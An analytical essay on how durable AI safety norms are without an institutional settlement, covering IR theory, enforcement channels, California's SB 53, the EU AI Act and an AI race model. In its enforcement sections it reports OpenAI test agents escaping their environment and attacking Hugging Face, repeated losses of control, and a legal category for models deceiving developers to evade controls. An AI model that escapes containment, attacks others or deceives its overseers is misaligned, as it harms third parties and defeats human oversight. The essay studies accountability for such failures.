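# The durability of AI safety norms without an institutional settlement

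## What a safety norm is and what it means for one to last

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how the people and organisations that build, regulate and use artificial intelligence should behave to keep it from causing serious harm. By the end of 2026 several were familiar, including the expectations that companies test powerful models before releasing them and report serious incidents instead of hiding them. Companies had put versions of these expectations in writing and governments had endorsed them. But the main parties had not agreed on whom the expectations bind, who settles disputes about them, or what each side gives up in return. Whether norms can last without such an agreement is an old question in international relations, because states have always lived with rules that no higher authority enforces.

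The actors fall into three groups. Developers are the companies that train AI models. Those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Governments make law, buy AI systems and negotiate with one another, but only a few, chiefly the United States and China, have frontier developers in their own countries. Users are the people and organizations that use a model, from individual subscribers to banks. The groups overlap, since an army that buys a model is both a government body and a user.

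### Norms, rules, laws, regimes and settlements

Political scientists largely agree on the definition of a norm given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998): a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" implies a judgment of right and wrong, which a mere regularity lacks. "Given identity" means that a norm applies to actors of a certain kind. For example, people may expect weeks of testing from a frontier developer and none from a student who trains a small model on a laptop.

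A rule is narrower than a norm. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defines rules as specific instructions to do something or to refrain from it. A rule may have no norm behind it. If every motorist drives a little over the speed limit and nobody minds, the limit is a rule but not a norm. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, refers to this gap when she writes that rules may lack "normative pull".

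A law is a rule that a public authority enacts and enforces. For example, companies that fail to comply with the European Union's AI Act face fines, as *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. Law between states is looser. Stimmer cites Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations during the 2003 Iraq war, who told an inquiry in 2009 that there were still conflicting opinions on whether the war was legal, and no "apex arbiter" to choose between them.

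Krasner defines a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which actors' expectations converge in one area. In a regime for testing AI models, the principle would be a belief about the world, such as that an untested model can do great damage. The norm would be that developers ought to test, and the rules would specify which tests to run and how long before release. The procedures would cover how the parties revise the tests or decide that a model has failed one. At the end of 2026, AI had much more in the way of principles and norms than rules and procedures.

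Krasner also distinguishes regimes from agreements, which are often "one-shot" deals. A regime outlasts the particular deal and makes the next one easier to reach.

A settlement is a bargain, accepted by the main parties, about whom the arrangement binds, who decides disputes and what each party gives up. Some writers call it an institutional bargain or compromise. A regime does not need a settlement. Krasner allows a regime's principles and norms to be implicit, so expectations can in theory converge through imitation and habit, without negotiation. The difficulty with AI safety is whether such a regime can last under strain.

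### A promise, a habit or a norm

Discussions of AI safety often conflate written commitments, regular behaviours and norms. Testing a model before release can be any or all of these, and the evidence for each is different.

Testing is easiest to find as a promise. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed with President Biden's administration on voluntary safeguards that included security testing. On 9 November 2026 a group of states and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration organised by President Macron of France; Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The developers that signed it commit, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators. A signature shows that a company was willing to sign, but not whether it tests anything or whether anyone would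 mind if it did not.

Testing can also be a habit that a developer keeps up for its own reasons. A faulty model drives customers away and invites lawsuits, so a prudent company might test every model without having promised anyone it would. But such a habit lasts only as long as the reason for it. Krasner cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that the limits both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, were not a regime because they rested on short-term calculation. When interests and power changed, so did behaviour.

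Testing is a norm when others believe a developer ought to do it and object when it does not. The word "expect" can mislead here because it covers both forecasts and demands. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was making a forecast about a diplomatic dialogue when he said in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Speakers at the Paris Peace Forum made a demand the same week when they said that children must never come into contact with untested AI models (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). Only demands of this sort make a norm. Whether enough people share a demand for it to count as a norm is a matter of degree. Finnemore and Sikkink treat norms as varying in strength,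 and a norm may hold in only one region or profession.

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so the evidence for one comes from what people say when someone breaches it. Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without testing it. If rivals, officials and customers don't object, there was probably no norm, even if the developer had signed a commitment. If they protest and the developer explains that the model was only a small update, or that an outside laboratory had tested its predecessor, both the protest and the excuse are evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink make this argument about land mines. The United States went on using them in South Korea while a norm against them was emerging, and it kept explaining why it had to, which it would have had no reason to do without the norm.

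Their method also keeps the norm separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If observers inferred the norm from the behaviour, using it to explain that behaviour would be circular. Keeping them separate also allows for a norm that people often break, and for a practice that everyone follows but nobody regards as a duty.

### Four signs that a norm lasts

A safety norm is durable to the extent that people would keep following it, and keep objecting when someone breaks it, after following it had become a disadvantage. An outsider can look for evidence of durability in whether people follow the norm when it puts them at a disadvantage, how they react when someone breaks it, and whether it survives changes in leadership and in relative power.

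The first consideration is how much a developer gives up by complying, because it usually gives up little. A developer that tests a model when no rival is close to a release follows the norm and also serves its own interest, so an observer cannot tell which motivated it. Compliance is even weaker evidence when the commitment is loose, since a promise to support outside evaluation "as appropriate" is hard to break. The cases worth studying are those where testing would delay a launch or lose a large contract and the developer tests anyway. Even then, the norm may not be the reason, since the developer may simply fear a lawsuit more than it values the contract.

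Reactions to a breach show whether the standard still holds. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Governments bug embassies and send spies under diplomatic cover, which is a sign that the diplomatic regime has weakened, but he takes their secrecy to mean that they are not challenging the principle. He contrasts this with the seizure of American diplomats by groups with the Iranian government's approval, which openly challenged the diplomatic regime itself. One breach therefore does not end a norm. A developer that skips a test and hides it, or apologises for it, leaves the expectation of testing in place. That expectation suffers far more harm if a developer announces that testing is pointless and nobody objects.

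This sign is imperfect because people hide things out of fear of punishment as well as respect for a standard, and a rival may protest only to hurt a competitor. Stimmer responds to the second worry that people who make self-serving arguments still need others to accept them, which limits how far anyone can bend a norm. That is a fair answer as long as the audience is paying attention.

Krasner says that a regime weakens as practice becomes steadily less consistent with its norms and rules. A change in the rules alone is a change within the regime, but when the parties abandon the norms themselves, the regime changes into something else or disappears. Telling the two kinds of change apart takes judgment. When industrial countries gave poorer countries trade preferences, in breach of the norm of equal treatment, they called this a temporary exception, while speakers for the poorer countries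 saw the same preferences as reflecting a new principle of redistribution. If a developer shortens its tests, people can disagree in the same way about whether it has updated a procedure or abandoned the norm.

A change of leadership shows whether more than one person ever held a norm. New chief executives and newly elected presidents inherit commitments that they did not choose and may dislike. If a company stops testing the month its founder leaves, testing was only the founder's preference. The American record is ambiguous. Biden's administration obtained promises of safeguards from seven companies in 2023, and President Trump obtained promises of independent audits from six in September 2026. The idea that someone should check developers' work came back under Trump even though he had long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation. But since his administration had to ask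 for new promises, it may not have been relying much on the old ones.

A norm is hardest to sustain when relative power changes. A leading developer can wait for test results, but a norm that suits the leader may look much less attractive to a company that has just fallen behind, or to a state whose rival has caught up. Susan Strange, the sharpest sceptic in Krasner's edited volume, argued that arrangements of this kind are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or the perception of national interest shifts. If conduct changes with every such shift, she is right and the norm adds nothing, but if conduct stays the same, that is evidence against her view.

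The four signs can conflict. For example, a norm may survive an election and then fail in a commercial race. The record also covers less than three and a half years, from the safeguards of July 2023 to December 2026, so even a norm that has held in every trial so far has faced only a few.

### Why there was no settlement in December 2026

AI companies signed several safety documents, but these lacked the parts of a settlement, beginning with a common list of parties. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) presents the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The Paris Call had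 different members. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. In early December Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten pledges that a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft as fellow signatories.

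The parties had not agreed on a judge either. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies undertook to hire the auditors by the end of the month, and that they "will aim to" have the committees meet by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor with access and independence is a real check, but it has no authority over a dispute between two companies, or between a company and a foreign government. The signatories of the Paris Call committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for serious incidents. But their declaration sets up no body to rule on disputes, and they only recognised the value of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

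The agreements had the least content on what each side would give up. Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, so no signatory gave up the right to build a model that another would consider too dangerous. Trump announced in November that he and President Xi of China would draw up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should take part in any military decision an AI system makes. China's state news agency used the broader wording that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

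The European Union and China still had binding AI rules for companies within their reach. In 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* had predicted roughly this outcome, a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Such a system can produce a good deal of order, but it has no final authority to resolve conflicts between its parts.

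Scholars of international relations hold five main views on how long norms can last without an institutional settlement. Realists, who explain politics by power and interest, expect a norm to last only while powerful actors gain from it. Theorists of reciprocity think that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain a norm without a central enforcer, each complying as long as the others do. G. John Ikenberry and others who study institutional bargains hold that lasting norms need a negotiated settlement in which the strong accept limits on their power and the weak accept the resulting order. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape conduct, argue that a norm can pass through a life cycle, from a few advocates to general acceptance, and survive disputes along the way. A fifth, historical view holds that lasting rules come after wars and crises, when the old arrangements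 have visibly failed.

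## How AI safety norms are set and enforced

AI safety norms reach developers and users through seven main channels: safety frameworks, usage policies, refusals and filters built into models, contracts, testing by government institutes, outside audits, and statutes. The channels differ in who writes the norm, who can see a breach, and who can punish one. In the first three, the developer does almost all of this itself.

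### What developers write for themselves and their customers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted something similar. The developer chooses the capabilities, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders see what it chooses to publish. Anthropic has added some checks, including an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly third-party review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Williams and Freund still think the company will in effect be "grading its own homework". Where no law applies, a developer that breaks its framework risks damaging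 its reputation and perhaps losing some staff and customers.

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as writing malware. The developer enforces the policy by scanning traffic on its own servers and closing accounts, which is quick and does not require a court. But a banned customer can open another account or go to another supplier. If a developer releases a model for download, it cannot monitor how people use it or cut them off.

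Refusals and classifiers are meant to make a breach impossible. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic has promised to keep classifiers, along with access and security controls, on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The weakness of this channel is that the developer can switch the safeguards off. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company puts safeguards in its released models but deliberately leaves them out during training and experiments. There can be good reasons to leave them out, since testing what a model can do requires letting it try. But it means that the safeguards customers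 encounter do not restrain the developer in its own laboratory.

### Buyers, government testers and auditors

A buyer and seller can set safety norms together in a contract. A bank buying an AI system, for example, can require test results or prompt notice of security incidents, and it can withhold payment, cancel or sue if the supplier fails to deliver. It will notice a breach only if the contract also gives it access to the right records. Members of the public usually cannot enforce a contract they did not sign. The terms depend on bargaining power and can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. In the Pentagon's 2026 contract dispute with Anthropic, Anthropic was the supplier and wanted to keep limits on use.

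Government institutes see much more than a customer does. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before release and publishes some of its findings. But developers give it access voluntarily and can stop. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the Institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI on six criteria drawn from political theory, and gives the Institute a failing mark on its power to correct developers. Its influence comes from what it finds and from the embarrassment a bad finding would cause.

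An outside auditor checks a developer against a written standard, so an audit is only as demanding as the standard. If the developer wrote it, the auditor can find that the company followed its own rules, but not that the rules were good enough. It also matters who hires the auditor and who reads the report, both of which the company controls under the White House accord. An auditor who reports to a public authority gives that authority findings to act on.

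Legislatures write statutes, usually after heavy lobbying by the companies concerned. Regulators and prosecutors can demand documents, and courts can impose fines or order a company to stop.

| Channel | Who writes the norm | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it, and with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer and its staff; outsiders see what it publishes | Critics, customers and staff, through lost reputation, business or labour; the state where a law applies |
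| Usage policy | The developer | The developer, for models it runs on its own servers | The developer, by restricting or closing accounts |
| Refusals and classifiers | The developer | The developer; users and researchers who get past them | The safeguard blocks the request; the developer can also ban the user |
| Contract | Buyer and seller | Either party, as far as the contract gives access | Either party, by withholding payment or service, cancelling or suing |
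| Government testing institute | The institute, with the developer's cooperation | The institute, while it has access | Nobody directly; the institute can publish or advise ministers |
| Outside audit | The developer, a standards body or a legislature | The auditor and whoever receives the report | Board, customers or regulator, depending on who commissioned the audit |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and whistleblowers | Regulators and courts, with fines and in some cases orders to stop |

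### How publishing a safety framework became a legal duty

The use of safety frameworks is one norm that has moved from the first row of the table to the last. Most leading developers already had a framework when California's legislature took up the subject in 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in which the legislators built directly on this practice. Their findings describe frameworks as something the major developers had already established voluntarily. Their only complaint is that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent and too thin to protect the public.

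California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack without human supervision. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on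 another reasonable schedule it sets.

The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of the developer duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

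OpenAI (2025) asked California in August to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final act includes a narrower provision, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if that standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates the California law.

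Opponents weakened California's SB 53, and the parts that survived best required what companies were already doing. The earlier text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor to send a summary to the Attorney General. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators removed the audits to address opposition, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

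Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), so its main duties were not yet in force in December 2026.

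The European Union has put the norm into law. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to manage the risk. Signing is voluntary and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

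Those duties have applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million.

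California cut audits from SB 53, but they came back in 2026, and both Illinois and California now have auditing laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported around the start of October that Newsom had recently signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. Some members of Congress were proposing compulsory security audits for developers of the most powerful models, but these were still under debate in mid-November, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

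### Why the duty can outlast the wish, and what it leaves open

A new chief executive who considers safety frameworks a waste of time can withdraw a voluntary one immediately. Anthropic needed no outside approval in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to have a framework and follow the version in force. The chief executive can rewrite it, but the developer must publish the new text within 30 days and give reasons for any material change. The duty ends only if the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or Congress overrides it.

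The law also gives other people reasons to maintain the norm. An elected attorney general can build a reputation on enforcing it. Lawyers Hirst and Hossain report that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for his office. Safety staff who report a violation have legal protection. Competitors above the same size threshold must also publish frameworks, so a company gains less by abandoning its own.

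The company still controls the content of its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. It does not specify where thresholds should lie or how strong safeguards must be. A company could write that it consults outside assessors when it sees fit, consult none, and still comply. It could also raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, publish a justification and carry on. Because a company must follow its framework, it has a reason to make it vaguer, since it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague commitment.

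There is some sign that companies are separating what they aspire to from what they can be fined for. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory obligations. If the law applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic can revise the scaling policy as freely as before. The European Commission has more say over content because it can tell a company that its measures are inadequate under the AI Act.

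Now that the norm is in a statute, it no longer depends on whether a company still wants it, but it does depend on politics in Sacramento and Washington. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI and says he opposed them all.

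### The first attempts at enforcement

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under it, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the case might become the first test of the act, while OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Watchdog groups cannot sue under the act, because the legislature gave that right only to the Attorney General.

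Bonta went to court nine months later over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, broke its own internal policies, and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

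The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still come into the case, since the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general. But it seems odd at first sight that the state leads with general laws when it has one specifically for frontier AI, especially since it accuses the company of ignoring its own policies.

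The text of SB 53 suggests two likely reasons. One is that the act provides only a penalty for a developer's breach, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up any profits it made through misconduct. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is far below the maximum under SB 53, though a court may count a great many violations.

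The other reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. According to the legislature's floor analysis, changes to the bill meant that some categories of incident would count only if they "actually result in harm". The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. An attack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts only under this fourth category. A serious loss of control during testing may therefore fall outside the duty to report.

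Other states have also gone to court. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless third parties oversaw it. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. In November, the California case still consisted of allegations, and no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

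### Do developers have to answer to anyone independent?

Rost claims that under voluntary commitments "no forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions". He applies a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which an organisation is accountable only if someone outside it can find out what it did, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Rost finds all three conditions missing. His example is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its policy, which some observers thought weakened the policy. No outside body had the power to question the change.

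This describes the promises themselves accurately, and it still held in December 2026. A company that broke the Paris Call or its own usage policy would face criticism, but neither document names a body the company must answer to. Rost's ratings are, as he says, one analyst's judgment. He understates the law on one point, describing SB 53 as covering reporting when it also makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own framework. That made the public promise enforceable in court, at least in California, months before he wrote.

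Voluntary promises can also lead to lawsuits without any special AI law. If a company falsely tells the public that it tests its models under strict control, a state can sue it for misleading people, and this kind of claim is a large part of California's case. A company's structure may give states another means of enforcement. In September 2025, when OpenAI was seeking to become a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. They added that their offices would enforce this requirement (MLex, 2025).

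These forums only partly meet Bovens's three requirements. On information, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. On explanation, a court hearing a deception claim asks whether the company told the truth, so a developer that openly announced a reckless test might have less to fear than one that overstated its precautions. The state's nuisance claim goes further, arguing that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the court accepts that argument, a judge would review the safety decision itself. On consequences, a judgment may come years after the incident.

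A prosecutor also chooses whom to sue. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. That is no defence if the allegations are true, but a standing forum, unlike a lawsuit, would put the same questions to every developer, including those whose agents had not yet attacked anyone. The Commission has had the powers to do this since August 2026 for models offered in the European Union. No federal body in the United States has comparable powers, although most of the leading developers are there.

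## The view that norms last only while power and interest support them

Realists in international relations argue that when nobody can enforce a promise between states, each state keeps it only while its own power and interests give it a reason to. They start from the fact that no court can compel the United States or China to answer for its conduct in the way that a California court can compel OpenAI.

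### Institutions as reflections of power

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues for this view from the assumptions that states have no authority above them, can each do the others some harm, cannot be certain what the others intend, want to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. Rivalry follows even if no state is aggressive, because a state that cannot rule out an attack and has nobody to call for help is safer if it is stronger than its neighbours, and its neighbours reason the same way.

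States in this position still make agreements, but fear of cheating and concern about relative gains make them reluctant. Cheating is most dangerous with weapons, because the cheat may gain a decisive lead. Relative gains are what a state gets from a deal compared with a rival, and a treaty that makes both sides richer can fail because it makes one of them richer faster. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can make agreements that roughly match the balance of power and ease fears of cheating, and he counts the arms control agreements of the Cold War among them.

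Mearsheimer therefore thinks institutions, which he defines as negotiated rules on how states should cooperate and compete, have little force of their own. He argues that the strongest states shape them to keep or enlarge their share of power. In his view, NATO was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, so once the Soviet Union had collapsed, the alliance had to disappear or rebuild itself around the new balance of power. NATO went on to admit most of the Soviet Union's former allies in Europe. Mearsheimer could call that rebuilding, but his forecast is hard to disprove if it covers both the alliance's end and its growth.

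The political scientist John Ruggie, replying to Mearsheimer, agrees that the United States pursued its interests after the Second World War. But he points out that American policymakers also had institutional aims, which shaped their approach to the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed those aims. American power alone did not determine what kind of order the United States would build.

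### Who pays for order

Even a rule that everyone wants needs somebody to bear its costs. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so severe because no country acted as stabiliser for the world economy. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that others could not sell, lend abroad in bad times and act as lender of last resort in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was able but unwilling. Each country protected itself, which left them all poorer.

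This idea grew into hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when one dominant state, or hegemon, holds most of the power. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that free trade needs such a state to begin and to continue. In 1981, Robert Gilpin explained why the arrangement decays. A hegemon's position tends to shift power towards other states, which have more to gain from challenging the order as they rise. The result may be a major war, followed by a new order that matches the new distribution of power.

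The United States is the nearest thing to a hegemon in AI. Leicht points out in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that American companies build most frontier models and that the country controls much of the supply chain for the chips that run them. The United States could pay for safety testing that every country could use, or refuse chips to countries whose developers do not test. But Leicht thinks Washington has no regulatory standard it wants to export and little interest in making concessions to allies. In Kindleberger's terms, it resembles the United States of 1930, which could have stabilised the world economy but was unwilling to.

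Norms may not need a hegemon to sustain them. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, shows that the theory depends on assuming both that the benefit is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, and that the remaining states cannot act together. If they can, a small group can share the work of providing what the hegemon used to provide. Snidal's models show that a hegemon's decline may even leave states better off overall, with a fairer division of the gains. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, concludes that hegemonic stability theory "may have died a natural death", though he thinks scholars learned a good deal from the debate over it.

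Frontier AI seems well suited to norms upheld by a small group, since few states and companies build the most capable models, but the group has to include the most important of them. The states that signed the Paris Call can share the cost of testing, but without the United States and China they do not govern most of the developers whose models need testing.

### How much a promise asks

Realists also have an answer to the objection that states mostly keep their agreements with hardly any enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply. But they doubt other scholars' conclusion that enforcement matters little and that help, transparency and talk will hold agreements together. States choose what to attempt, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break. The paper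 compares those scholars to a school board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

The board member did not measure difficulty, which Downs and colleagues call depth when they write about treaties. They define depth as the share of the possible benefits of cooperation that an agreement captures, but in practice they measure it by how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have cut its tariff from 100 to 90 per cent anyway, a treaty that sets a limit of 90 has no depth for that country, and perfect compliance is no evidence that the treaty changed its behaviour.

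Their model of a tariff treaty shows why depth and enforcement go together. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and either can answer cheating by raising its own tariffs again for a number of rounds. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In their example, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

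Proponents of this view have fair support in the historical record. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of launchers, but by their count it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its signatories cheated on it. For more than two decades, oil tanker operators ignored limits on dumping oil at sea. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

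They are less convincing on the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They call it shallow partly because most of the cuts came before states ratified it. But companies may have cut early because they expected a rule, in which case the agreement changed behaviour before it took effect. Judging a treaty's depth always involves guessing what would have happened without it, so the judgement is only as reliable as that guess.

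By this measure, most written AI safety norms are shallow for the leading companies. California's SB 53 mostly requires what they were already doing, and many of the Paris Call's commitments apply only where a company finds them appropriate.

The depth of a promise also depends on who makes it and when. A duty to test is shallow for a developer with a long lead and gets deeper as its rivals catch up. A norm can therefore look secure for years and then become deep, even if its wording stays the same.

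### How a race sets the level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. If μ is 10, capability can add up to ten points to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds at most one.

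The winner's AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *s*, and the other teams' precautions do not affect it. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The teams do not care who wins when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. Enmity is close to what Mearsheimer means by a concern for relative gains.

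The model predicts that teams will settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are *n* teams, none of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε, so it expects to lose ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

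*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both push safety down.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the runner-up by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the runner-up could profitably overtake it by taking fewer precautions. A leader with a close rival therefore takes hardly any precautions.

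The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

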